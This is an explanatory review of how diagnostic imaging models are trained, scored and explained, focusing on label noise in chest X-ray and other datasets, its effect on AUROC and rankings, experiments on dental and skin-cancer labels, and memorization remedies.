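# Robustness of clinical imaging models to label noise, scarce data and explanation variability

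## How a diagnostic imaging model is trained, scored and explained

A diagnostic imaging model is a computer program that estimates whether a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, CT scan, skin photograph or tissue slide, shows signs of disease. Developers train it on many images, each labeled with the diseases the patient had, by adjusting the program until its output matches the labels. A doctor usually sees the result as a short list of suspected findings, often with a colored overlay, called a heat map, that marks the parts of the image that supposedly drove the output. The model is robust if its diagnoses and heat maps remain reliable when some labels are wrong, when there are few training images, or when someone retrains the model or computes the heat map by another method.

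### From labeled images to a trained model

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121, a very common kind of classifier, on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). DenseNet-121 is a neural network with 121 layers. It detects edges and textures in its early layers and larger patterns in its later ones. ChestX-ray14 labels each X-ray for the presence or absence of 14 findings, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and edema (fluid in the lungs). Software produced these labels by searching radiologists' written reports for mentions of each finding.

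A label of this sort covers the whole image and gives no location, so a classifier can learn to detect pneumonia without any information about where in the lung it was. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), a paper on a Thai chest X-ray system, points out that whole-image labels are far more plentiful than hand-drawn outlines.

Before training, software brings all the images to one size and one brightness scale. Each image then passes through the layers, which combine its pixel values using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The last layer produces one number *z* per finding, and a standard formula turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

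p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training compares this score with the label *y*, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. The usual measure of the mismatch, the loss, is

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

and after each batch of images the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Suppose the label records no edema. A score of 0.6 then costs 0.92, and a score of 0.99 costs 4.6, so a confident disagreement with the label pulls hard on the weights. The formula is the same whether the model or the label is at fault.

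Training also involves chance, because the weights start at random values and the images are processed in random order. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so two training runs on the same data with different seeds end with different weights.

Developers divide their images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights and the validation set to make decisions about the model, such as when to stop training. They keep the test set aside until the end and use it to compute the published score. All of a patient's images have to go in the same set, because X-rays of one person look alike and a model could score higher on patients whose images it was trained on. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, the NIH test set held 21,834 X-rays of 6,161 patients.

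A test set from the same hospital shares that hospital's machines, patients and reporting habits with the training data. External validation removes this overlap by testing the model on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. The DenseNet-121 underwent two such tests, on 720 X-rays from Stanford Hospital in California and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. In these tests, the reference standard (the best available determination of the truth) was the consensus of three or five radiologists.

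### From a score to a reported finding

A model reports disease only when its score exceeds a set value, called the operating threshold. An invented example shows how much the threshold affects what the model reports. Of 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 show a pleural effusion (fluid around a lung), and a model scores them as follows.

| Model's score | X-rays with effusion | X-rays without effusion |
|---|---|---|
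| 0.50 or more | 10 | 5 |
| 0.10 to 0.49 | 75 | 85 |
| Below 0.10 | 15 | 810 |
| All | 100 | 900 |

With the threshold at 0.50, the model flags 15 X-rays. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that it flags, is 10 out of 100, or 10%. Its specificity, the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, is 895 out of 900, or 99.4%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are diseased, is 10 out of 15, or 67%.

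The most common summary of a classifier's performance, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If a pair in the same band counts as half and a pair with the diseased case in a higher band counts as one, the total is about 79,000, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. That is good by the usual standards, even though the same model missed nine in ten effusions in the example above.

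Lowering the threshold to 0.10 raises sensitivity to 85%. Specificity drops to 90% and precision to 49%, because the model now flags 90 healthy X-rays. The AUROC stays at 0.88, since no score has changed. Accuracy, the share of all cases the model gets right, falls from 90.5% to 89.5%, although the model catches 75 more effusions. A program that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate. Precision also depends on how common the disease is. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had an effusion, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 17 correct flags and 98 false ones.

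Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often the finding is present. Suppose the 160 X-rays in the middle band have an average score of 0.20. If the model were calibrated, about 32 of them would have effusions. The table has 75, so the scores are far too low. The AUROC does not detect this because it depends only on how the scores rank the patients. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, but fewer patients would pass any fixed threshold.

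Researchers choose the threshold by applying a rule to validation data. *Cyst-X* (2025), a study of MRI scans of pancreatic cysts, used the lowest threshold that kept specificity at 90% or more. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) chose thresholds that maximized the F1 score, an average of precision and sensitivity that is pulled toward the lower of the two. It then applied the same thresholds to data from other institutions, on the grounds that hospitals can rarely readjust them.

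A threshold that works at one hospital can fail badly at another. Chapagai and colleagues' classifier caught 42.4% of the X-rays labeled with edema at the NIH, but with the same threshold it caught only 0.8% (1 of 121) at Stanford, even though its AUROC for edema there was still above 0.82. Sensitivity can also rise at the second hospital. Another model in the study, with a different architecture, caught 49.5% of cases of atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) at the NIH and 70.0% at Stanford. A model can also have high accuracy while missing most cases. In *Cyst-X*, one model had 85.6% accuracy and 92.4% specificity at an outside center, but its sensitivity was 12.5%.

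Choosing a new threshold does not always restore a classifier's performance on noisy images. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) tested classifiers on head CT images with simulated noise. At a threshold of 0.5, one version of a classifier flagged none of 242 slices with a lesion at two of the five noise settings. Far lower thresholds, chosen on validation data to catch at least 90% of lesions, caught nearly all the lesions in the test images but left at most 37.4% of the lesion-free slices unflagged.

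### The heat map beside the finding

After the model flags an X-ray, a separate procedure called an attribution method can compute a heat map for that flag. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods, works backward from the model's score to the network's last convolutional layer to estimate how much each region contributed. This produces a coarse map, which the software enlarges and overlays on the X-ray. The score does not depend on the map, and a different attribution method can produce a different map for the same score.

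The reason for showing a heat map is that sensitivity and AUROC measure how often a model is right, but not why. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes pneumothorax (air around a lung) models that relied on the chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a model does well on patients who already have a drain but may fail on those who still need one. A heat map centered on the drain could reveal this shortcut, but only if the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used. A map can also be merely plausible, meaning that it highlights what an expert would consider relevant, whether or not the model used it.

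### How widely hospitals use these models

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI products it has authorized for sale, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the list had 1,614 devices in September 2026, of which 1,230 (76%) were in radiology. The count covers decisions through June 29, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

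The FDA's list is a rough guide to the number of diagnostic models. The FDA calls it incomplete because the agency finds devices mainly by searching their public summaries for AI terms. However, the radiology entries also include whole MRI scanners and planning software, not just programs that detect disease.

GigHz also cautions in *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) that its count of authorizations does not measure use. Figures on use come largely from vendors. Aidoc (2026), which sells diagnostic support software, says it reaches nearly 2,000 hospitals worldwide. There is much less evidence that the devices benefit patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every device authorized up to December 2025 and found three with studies of outcomes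 such as death or readmission.

Nearly all of this concerns models with a fixed set of outputs. A single-task classifier has one output and the DenseNet-121 has 14, each with its own score and threshold. A vision-language model combines image analysis with text generation and can draft the radiologist's report. The software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), for example, uses the current image, earlier images, the patient's history and previous reports to produce a draft for a radiologist to edit and approve. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, describes this as a challenge to the usual ways of validating such products. One reason is that a written report has no score to compare with a threshold, so an evaluator must first work out which findings it contains.

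The term "foundation model" can refer to either a model that writes reports or an ordinary detector. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses it for models that first learn general features from large collections of mostly unlabeled data and then need few labels for a particular task. The chest X-ray product in Hall (2026), *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, is a detector that finds and locates abnormalities.

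Report-drafting models are at an earlier stage of regulatory approval. Mesko found no generative AI among the authorized devices as of September 2026, and Harrison.ai's product has a designation meant to speed its review but no clearance. In the European Union, a2z Radiology AI obtained certification in November 2026 for CT software that supports detection and report drafting. Research use is already large. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* reports that its investigational models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million exams by October 22, 2026.

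### Three problems that an average can hide

Label noise is disagreement between the label recorded for an image and the patient's true condition. A radiologist may have missed the disease, or the software that searched the report may have misclassified a sentence. Label errors can distort the model's weights during training and cause correct predictions to be marked wrong during testing. At the NIH, 36% of the DenseNet-121's 19,862 flags agreed with the recorded label. The other 64% must be a mixture of model errors and label errors, but the count alone does not show how many there are of each.

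Data are scarce because labeling takes experts' time and privacy rules restrict the sharing of images. Even a large dataset can contain few cases of a given disease. The NIH test set has 21,834 X-rays but only 276 with pneumonia, and the Stanford set has ten with a lung lesion, so finding or missing a single lesion changes the measured sensitivity by ten percentage points. A model trained on only a few cases can learn to rely on a feature those patients share by chance, and which feature it learns may depend on the random seed.

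Explanation variability is the tendency of heat maps to change in response to things that should not affect them. A developer who retrains a model with a new random seed may get almost the same AUROC but a different map for the same patient. Switching the attribution method can also change the map, even when the model stays the same. The doctor sees only one map and cannot tell how the others would have looked.

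A model can have a good average score and still have all of these problems, which is a reason to study them together. The DenseNet-121's AUROC at the NIH was 0.847, averaged over 14 findings and thousands of patients. If the test labels contain the same kinds of error as the training labels, a model can score well partly by reproducing those errors. A rare finding with only a few dozen cases barely changes the average, and the heat maps are not part of the calculation. The problems may also worsen one another. One wrong label among 50 examples of a disease matters more than one among 5,000, and a model trained on few or faulty labels may depend more on its random seed, which would make its heat maps less stable.

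## Where wrong labels come from and how they distort a test result

Some of the DenseNet-121's disputed flags at the NIH must result from wrong labels. A label can be wrong because a radiologist misread the image, because someone converted the report into categories incorrectly, or because the categories do not fit the disease. Some findings are mislabeled much more often than others.

### How wrong labels enter a dataset

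Most large chest X-ray collections take their labels from radiology reports. *CheXpert* (2019) holds 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital, and its software marks each of 14 observations as positive, negative or uncertain. *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images* describes how the software searches the report's closing summary, the impression, for phrases that radiologists compiled, then sorts each mention into one of the three classes. A mention that it cannot sort counts as positive, and a finding that the summary never mentions stays blank. The software can therefore mark a disease as present because the radiologist worded the summary unusually, and it gives no label to a small effusion that the radiologist thought too minor to include.

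Radiologists also write reports for colleagues who know the patient, so one who compares a diseased lung with last week's X-ray may write only "no interval change". *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, a multi-center experiment, points out that software can file that X-ray under "no findings". Hedged wording is another difficulty. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) note in *Clinical Expert Uncertainty Guided Generalized Label Smoothing for Medical Noisy Label Learning* that radiologists routinely write "probable" or "cannot be excluded". A yes-or-no label erases the difference between these phrases.

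Better text mining would remove only some of these errors, because reports and images differ even when experts label both. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals without seeing the reports, and labelled the 650 reports without seeing the images. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. Of 794 positive findings on the images, 469 (59%) were negative in the report labels. The reports probably left out many of these findings, since the comparison has no separate class for findings that a report does not mention. Of 618 positive findings in the reports, 245 (40%) were negative on the images. The report labels lacked 75% of the atelectasis cases seen on the images. For consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material),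 63% of the positives in the reports had no positive label on the image.

Readers of the same image disagree too. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases on which two readers agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Zero means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters for rare findings. Two people who each mark a random 2% of X-rays as diseased will agree on 96% of them, with a kappa of zero. In the Cambridge data, kappa between the two image readers was 0.67 for pleural effusion but only 0.15 for atelectasis. Between the two report readers it was 0.80 to 0.94, presumably because the author of the report had already done the interpreting. Consistent labels can still miss the target, however. The report readers agreed almost perfectly on consolidation (0.94), yet kappa between report and image labels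 was about 0.22. Even the part of the report matters. In MIMIC-CXR, another public collection, labels from the "findings" and "impression" sections of the same reports had an average kappa of 0.31.

A majority vote among several radiologists reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. Eight radiologists labeled the 500 X-rays of the CheXpert test set for 14 classes, and the official "gold" label is the majority vote of five of them, chosen at random from 56 possible panels. Abdalla and Fine (2023) re-sampled the panels in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment* (*Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*) to measure how much the labels depend on the choice of readers. The catalog entry for the data, *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019), reports agreement above 90% for pneumothorax and for support devices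 such as tubes and pacemakers. Agreement was low for pneumonia and consolidation, so a model's score on those two findings depends partly on which radiologists were on the panel.

The 90% agreement on pneumothorax covers all 500 test images, most of which show no pneumothorax, and agreement that it is absent counts as much as agreement that it is present. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* reports much lower agreement. Two radiologists checked 120 public X-rays, and each agreed with fewer than 40% of CheXpert's pneumothorax labels. For pneumonia, the figures were 35% and 15%. The lower pneumothorax figure appears to cover only images that already carried the label, and it compares radiologists with labels extracted from reports. A dataset can therefore have high overall agreement on a finding even when most of its positive labels are doubtful.

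Some errors come from the list of categories. Labeling schemes range from a few selected labels to hierarchies of more than 180, according to *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports*. *Prevention is better than cure* (2023), a case study of chest X-ray annotation, found that "consolidation" overlaps strongly with "infiltration", so two radiologists who agree about the patient can record different labels. A category can also merge different conditions. Most cases labeled emphysema in one public dataset showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin and not the lung disease, according to Health Imaging's *Publicly available imaging datasets may not be as reliable as radiologists think*. "No finding" means only that nothing on the list was present, so an X-ray showing a cavity from tuberculosis can receive that label. *Augmenting the CXR8 Chest Radiograph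 Dataset* (2019) describes how radiologists re-read part of the NIH collection for signs of pneumonia, using separate categories for "Normal" and "No Opacity/Not Normal".

The annotators' skill and care also matter. In *Prevention is better than cure*, an expert rechecked ten images that each of 17 radiologists had marked "no findings", and many findings were missing from the labels. Annotators without radiology training probably make more such mistakes, but a spot check may not reveal this. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares labeling to tossing a weighted coin. If three of five radiologists see a finding and two do not, a sixth radiologist should match the majority about 60% of the time, while someone guessing at random would match it 50% of the time. On CheXpert images with such a split, independent radiologists matched the majority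 in only 63% of cases. Checking student annotators on ambiguous images will therefore reveal little about their skill.

Finally, the image may not contain enough information to determine the correct label. Pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis that also depends on symptoms and laboratory tests, but CheXpert kept it as a label for images that suggest infection. Airspace filling can be infection, edema or bleeding, and the senior radiologist in the Cambridge study attributed many disagreements to the missing patient history. Adding more readers cannot supply the missing information. Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, in a talk reported in AuntMinnie's *SIIM* (2023), argued for training on data that do not depend on expert interpretation. A later CT scan or biopsy can provide such a label, but only some patients have one.

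### Three patterns of label noise

Researchers describe label noise with a transition matrix, a table whose entry T_ij is the probability that a case of true class *i* carries the recorded label *j*. The entries in each row add up to 1. For a single finding, the matrix has two rows. An invented set of 1,000 X-rays shows how to read it.

| True condition | Recorded positive | Recorded negative | All |
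|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| Healthy | 20 | 882 | 902 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The labels miss 18 of 98 diseased patients, so the first row of the matrix is 0.82 and 0.18. They mark 20 of 902 healthy patients as diseased, so the second row is 0.02 and 0.98.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes patterns of label noise by what the probability of an error depends on. With symmetric noise, every wrong class is equally likely. An annotator who sorts skin photographs into seven diagnoses and sometimes clicks the wrong menu line would produce roughly this pattern. If 12% of labels are wrong, a photograph has a 2% chance of getting each of the six wrong diagnoses. With asymmetric noise, mislabeled images mainly get the label of a similar class, as when annotators record melanomas as harmless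 moles but almost never as blood-vessel growths.

Both patterns use one matrix for all images, but with instance-dependent noise the matrix changes from image to image. For example, a thin rim of air behind a rib is easier to miss than a pneumothorax that has collapsed a whole lung, although both belong to the same class. This pattern is the most realistic and the hardest to simulate. Ma and colleagues use a trained model's own confusions to choose each wrong label, but they draw each image's chance of being mislabeled at random. Their simulated errors therefore resemble the kinds of errors people make, but they aren't concentrated in the hard cases.

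Researchers can also study real label errors instead of simulating them. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* pairs labels mined from NIH reports with radiologists' later re-reading of about 30,000 of the same X-rays. It uses the mined labels as a noisy version of the re-read ones, so it doesn't have to assume a pattern for the errors.

### Disagreement as information

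Using a transition matrix means assuming that each image has one true label. When readers disagree, some researchers prefer to keep that disagreement in the label. Abdalla and Fine recommend soft labels where appropriate, which record a degree of belief instead of a yes or no. For example, if three of five radiologists see consolidation, the soft label could be 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues take the degree of belief from the wording of the report. They score each finding from −3 (definitely absent) through 0 (undecided) to 3 (definitely present) and convert the score *u* into a training target. For a positive score the formula is

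r = 1 − 0.417 |u|, target = 1 − r/2

Scores of 0, 1 and 2 give targets of 0.5, 0.71 and 0.92. A score of 3 gives 1.125, which is deliberately above 1, the highest possible probability, to make confident reports count for more in training. These targets came partly from tuning. A hospital that wanted true probabilities would have to follow up patients and count how often each hedged finding proved real.

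The main difficulty with soft labels is that a split vote can mean either that the image is ambiguous or that it shows a faint finding some readers overlooked. Discussion between readers can distinguish the two cases. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (2019) reports that panels of three radiologists often recovered difficult findings that only one member had seen at first, and that a majority vote would have discarded. The Cambridge data show a similar pattern. Fytas and colleagues tested simple rules for merging two readers' labels against the senior radiologist's decisions. For atelectasis, recording the finding if either reader saw it gave a kappa of about 0.90, while requiring both readers to see it gave 0.21, so the senior radiologist mostly sided with the reader who had seen something. Elangovan and colleagues would reply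 that the senior radiologist's decision is one more opinion, which a different senior radiologist might not share.

### What wrong test labels do to the AUROC

Label errors in the test set change the measured score even if the model stays the same. Let *a* be the share of recorded positives that are in fact healthy, and *b* the share of recorded negatives that are in fact diseased. In the table of 1,000 X-rays, *a* is 20/100 = 0.20 and *b* is 18/900 = 0.02. Let *A* be the true AUROC, computed from pairs of truly diseased and truly healthy cases. The observed AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random recorded positive higher than a random recorded negative. Each of the two labels can be right or wrong, so there are four kinds of pair.

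| Recorded positive is really | Recorded negative is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the recorded positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | Healthy | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Diseased | Diseased | (1 − a)b | 1/2 |
| Healthy | Healthy | a(1 − b) | 1/2 |
| Healthy | Diseased | ab | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the four products gives

observed AUROC = (1 − a − b) × true AUROC + (a + b)/2

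For a model with a true AUROC of 0.95, the observed value is 0.78 × 0.95 + 0.11 = 0.851. A perfect model would score 0.89 on the same labels. The gap between two models also shrinks to 78% of its true size, which makes a real improvement harder to detect.

Wrong labels distort test results most when the finding is rare. If the same labeling process is applied to 1,000 patients of whom only ten have the disease, it correctly labels about eight of the ten and wrongly marks about 22 healthy patients as having it. About 22 of the 30 positive labels are then wrong, so *a* rises to 0.73. The model with a true AUROC of 0.95 now scores about 0.62, although neither the model nor the labelers have become worse.

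The formula assumes that, among both diseased and healthy patients, those with wrong labels get the same range of scores as those with correct labels. Errors that cluster in hard cases break this assumption. Suppose there are 100 diseased and 900 healthy patients. The model scores 80 obvious cases higher than any healthy patient, but it cannot tell the other 20, which are faint, from healthy ones. Its true AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. If the radiologists who labelled the test set missed the same 20 faint cases, every recorded positive outscores every recorded negative, and the observed AUROC is 1.00. The formula would have predicted 0.89. Errors in easy cases push the observed AUROC below the formula's prediction. If software files an obvious, long-standing effusion under "no findings", the model is penalised heavily for its correct high score.

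Errors that met the assumption also could not change the order of the models, except by chance in a finite test. But Fytas and colleagues found that the order changed greatly when they switched between image and report labels. The model that ranked first for atelectasis on the report labels ranked ninth on the image labels. For consolidation, the model that ranked first on the image labels ranked 13th on the report labels. Among vision-language models fine-tuned for the task, the two atelectasis rankings had a correlation of only 0.21. Some of this disagreement is due to chance, since these models had similar scores. Fytas and colleagues also think the two kinds of label record different things, with image labels describing what the image shows and report labels describing what the radiologist concluded from the whole case. Whatever the cause, a hospital choosing a product from such a ranking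 could pick a different one depending on the labels.

Test results are most misleading when a model has learned the labelers' systematic errors and the test labels share them. A network trained on the emphysema labels described above could learn to detect air under the skin. If the test labels came from the same process, it would score well on "emphysema" but be of little use for detecting the lung disease. Only labels from a different process would expose the fault. Health Imaging describes a study of pneumothorax in which networks trained on report-mined labels did well on NIH data but much worse on 525 X-rays from an emergency department in Singapore. The change of hospital may account for part of that drop.

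Doubtful test labels can also make a weak model seem as good as experts. Elangovan and colleagues sorted the CheXpert test images by how many of five radiologists agreed, then compared three other radiologists with general-purpose AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. On the 345 images where all five agreed about support devices, the three radiologists had an F1 score of 0.98 and both models scored 0.76. On the 50 images with a three-to-two split, the radiologists fell to 0.72 and the models scored 0.74 and 0.75. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 came within 0.02 of the radiologists overall, but its score was half theirs on the unanimous images. This last comparison is unreliable because only about six of the 162 unanimous images showed an enlarged heart. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This is more informative than dropping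 the disputed images, which would leave only easy cases.

### The dental calculus experiment

Büttner, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning*, tested the effect directly by training models on labels with known errors and scoring them on both faulty and accurate labels. The models had to find calculus (hardened plaque) on bitewings, which are X-rays of the back teeth. The researchers started with 4,837 bitewings from a Berlin university clinic and kept the 1,746 (36.1%) that showed calculus. The abstract gives 2,584, which does not match that percentage. One dentist drew the tightest possible box around each deposit, and a second checked the boxes.

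The researchers then added errors to the boxes in two ways. For consistent noise, they kept each box's center and multiplied its area by a fixed factor, from 0.1 to 100. For inconsistent noise, they imitated three annotators who had each labeled a third of the images. One third kept its accurate boxes, another got boxes that were too large, and the last got boxes that were too small, with area errors of 10% to 90%. They trained YOLOv5, a standard object detector, on each version five times with different splits of the data.

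A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the predicted and labeled boxes was at least half of the total area they covered together. The score was mean average precision, which combines precision and sensitivity over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. With accurate boxes for both training and testing, the score was 0.77.

Doubling the area of the training boxes cut the score on accurate test labels to 0.24. Geometry explains much of this drop. A box with twice the area of the true one, perfectly centered on it, has an overlap of exactly one half, so any further loss of overlap makes it a miss. When the test boxes were enlarged in the same way, the score did not change significantly until the boxes were more than 60 times too large, and at six times the true area it rose a little. The model had learned both where the calculus was and how large the annotators drew their boxes,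 so it scored well on test labels with the same error. This account fits a heat map of one example detection made with SHAP, a method that hides patches of the image and records how the output changes. Even with boxes 100 times too large, the calculus itself still contributed strongly to the detection.

Boxes that were too small lowered the score on both kinds of test label. The authors suggest that these boxes contained too little of the deposit for the model to learn from, and that a very small box misses the required overlap if it is even slightly misplaced.

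When the training labels had inconsistent deviations of 20%, the score on equally inconsistent test labels fell to 0.74. On accurate test labels, the score did not drop significantly until deviations reached 30%, and then only to 0.76. The model had averaged out much of the annotators' disagreement, and the noisy test labels made it look worse than it was. Noisy test labels can therefore hide the harm from noisy training labels if both share a consistent error, or exaggerate it if the errors vary from one image to the next.

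The experiment covers one task, one detector and one clinic, and it changes only the size of the boxes. No deposit went unlabeled and no healthy tooth got a box, so the results do not measure the effect of missed or invented diagnoses. The p-values are also a poor guide to the size of the effects. The fall from 0.77 to 0.24 and the fall from 0.77 to 0.74 both have p = 0.008, the smallest value this test can produce with five runs per group. However, the gap between 0.24 on accurate labels and an almost unchanged score on enlarged ones is too large to be due to chance. Each test set held a fifth of the images, so a team with oversized boxes could have found the problem by carefully relabeling only that fifth.

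## What wrong training labels do to a model, and which remedies help

The dental detector averaged out errors that varied from image to image, but it learned the consistent one. Classifiers also average out scattered errors at first, but if training goes on long enough, a network with millions of weights can learn the wrong labels one by one, which researchers call memorization.

### How a network memorizes wrong labels

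Each training image pulls the model's score p toward its label y, with a strength equal to the gap between them, p − y. Suppose 100 X-rays show the same clear sign of an effusion, but 20 are labeled negative. At the start every score is 0.5, so each image pulls with strength 0.5. The 80 correct labels outweigh the 20 wrong ones, so the score rises for all 100 X-rays and the model classifies even the mislabeled ones correctly.

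At a score of 0.8 the pulls balance, because 80 × 0.2 equals 20 × 0.8. A model that could detect only the shared sign would stop there. A large network can keep fitting the labels, because each X-ray also has unique details, such as the exact position of a wire. At this point each mislabeled image pulls four times as hard as a correctly labeled one, so more training mostly ties such details to wrong labels. Eventually the scores are near 1 for the 80 and near 0 for the 20. The weights that produce these scores also affect the scores of new patients, and accuracy falls.

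Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that the same two phases occur in a simple linear classifier with nearly as many input features as training examples, so memorization is not limited to deep networks. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) had already shown, in experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, that networks learn simple patterns first.

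The benchmark LNMBench (Ma and colleagues, December 2025) compares ordinary training with ten noise-robust methods on seven medical image datasets. One of these, PathMNIST, has 107,180 image patches of colorectal tissue in nine classes. With 50% instance-dependent noise in the training labels, the test accuracy of ordinary training rose to 76.6% at its best epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell to an average of 56.5% over the last five epochs.

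Peak accuracy depends on the pattern of the errors. When the researchers spread the 50% of wrong labels evenly over the other classes, accuracy reached 93.8% at the best epoch but fell to 52.3% by the end of training. In this case the right label is eight times as common as any single wrong one, so the correct pattern stays easy to find. When errors go mainly to one or two similar classes, the right label outnumbers the most common wrong one by much less.

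Human labeling errors are harder to handle than simulated ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared annotators' real errors on everyday photographs with simulated errors at the same rate, and found that networks memorized the human errors more easily. It attributes this to people mislabeling images whose features partly support the wrong label.

### Two experiments from 2020

Two early medical studies tested how much label noise a model can tolerate. *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise* trained a DenseNet-121 to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. It used 15,783 images from two South Korean hospitals, with labels checked by a radiologist against CT scans, and samples of the same size from the NIH and CheXpert collections. The study randomly flipped between 1% and 32% of the training labels and left the validation and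 test labels unchanged.

| Training labels flipped | Fall in AUROC, CT-checked labels | Fall in AUROC, NIH | Fall in AUROC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.080 | −0.012 | −0.005 |
| 2% | 0.097 | −0.020 | 0.003 |
| 8% | 0.118 | 0.031 | 0.048 |
| 16% | 0.197 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 32% | 0.176 | 0.111 | 0.028 |

The paper reports that model performance fell significantly with as little as 2% noise in the CT-checked labels, but did not fall significantly with up to 16% noise in the public datasets. It attributes this difference to the public labels already being so noisy that a little more had no effect.

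That explanation is plausible for the flat curves. A radiologist who re-read 200 of the NIH images agreed with only about two thirds of the labels. If a third of the labels are wrong at random, flipping 16% of all labels raises the error rate only from 33% to 39%, because some flips correct existing errors. Errors in the public test labels also make the damage look smaller. If a third of them are wrong in each class, the measured fall in AUROC is only a third of the true fall, by the formula in the previous section.

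Noise already in the labels does not explain the steep drop in AUROC. One percent of the Korean training set is at most 125 X-rays, and it is hard to see how randomly flipping so few labels could lower AUROC by 0.08. The drop was also smaller at 32% noise than at 16%. The researchers trained only one model per noise level, for 20 epochs, so differences between training runs may account for much of the pattern. The p-values don't resolve this, since for CheXpert a drop of 0.048 has p = 0.86 while a smaller drop of 0.028 has p < 0.001.

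The skin cancer study is more informative because its label errors were real. Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, used 804 photographs of melanomas and harmless moles with biopsy results. An average of 21 dermatologists judged each photograph, and their majority vote differed from the biopsy result in 277 cases (34%). The researchers trained networks on each set of labels and tested them on both sets.

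| Training labels | Accuracy on dermatologists' labels | Accuracy on biopsy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' majority | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Biopsy | 64.5% | 73.8% |

Training on the dermatologists' labels lowered the network's accuracy against the biopsy by almost ten percentage points. The network had learned to predict some of the dermatologists' mistakes. Their majority vote was right for 65% of the test images, so if its errors had been unpredictable, even a perfect melanoma detector would have matched it only 65% of the time. The network matched it 75.0% of the time, as the table shows. The network's sensitivity and specificity against the biopsy (70% and 59%) were also close to the dermatologists' (72% and 59%).

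A network learns such mistakes first, as part of the common pattern, so stopping training before it starts to memorize would not remove them. The study probably overstates the problem in ordinary skin datasets, because doctors had found all of its lesions suspicious enough to biopsy, and dermatologists make fewer errors on typical cases.

### Changing the loss

Some remedies keep every image and every label but change how the training program scores a mismatch. Transition-matrix methods do this by modeling the labeling process. The network estimates the probability of each true class, and the program multiplies these estimates by the transition matrix to predict the recorded label:

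predicted share of label j = Σᵢ pᵢ Tᵢⱼ

In the previous section's invented matrix, a diseased patient has an 18% chance of a negative label. With that matrix applied, a model that is certain of disease predicts a negative label with probability 0.18, so its loss on such a label is only 1.7. Under the ordinary loss, a model that gives disease a score of 0.99 has a loss of 4.6 on a negative label. Memorizing the error therefore reduces the loss much less when the matrix is applied.

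The matrix is hard to estimate without the true labels. Older methods need "anchor points", images that certainly belong to one class. The two methods in LNMBench don't. T-Revision starts from a rough matrix and adjusts it during training, while VolMinNet finds the most compact matrix that fits the recorded labels. Both use one matrix for all images, but under instance-dependent noise the matrix varies between images. On PathMNIST with 50% such noise, both ended at about 54%, slightly below ordinary training.

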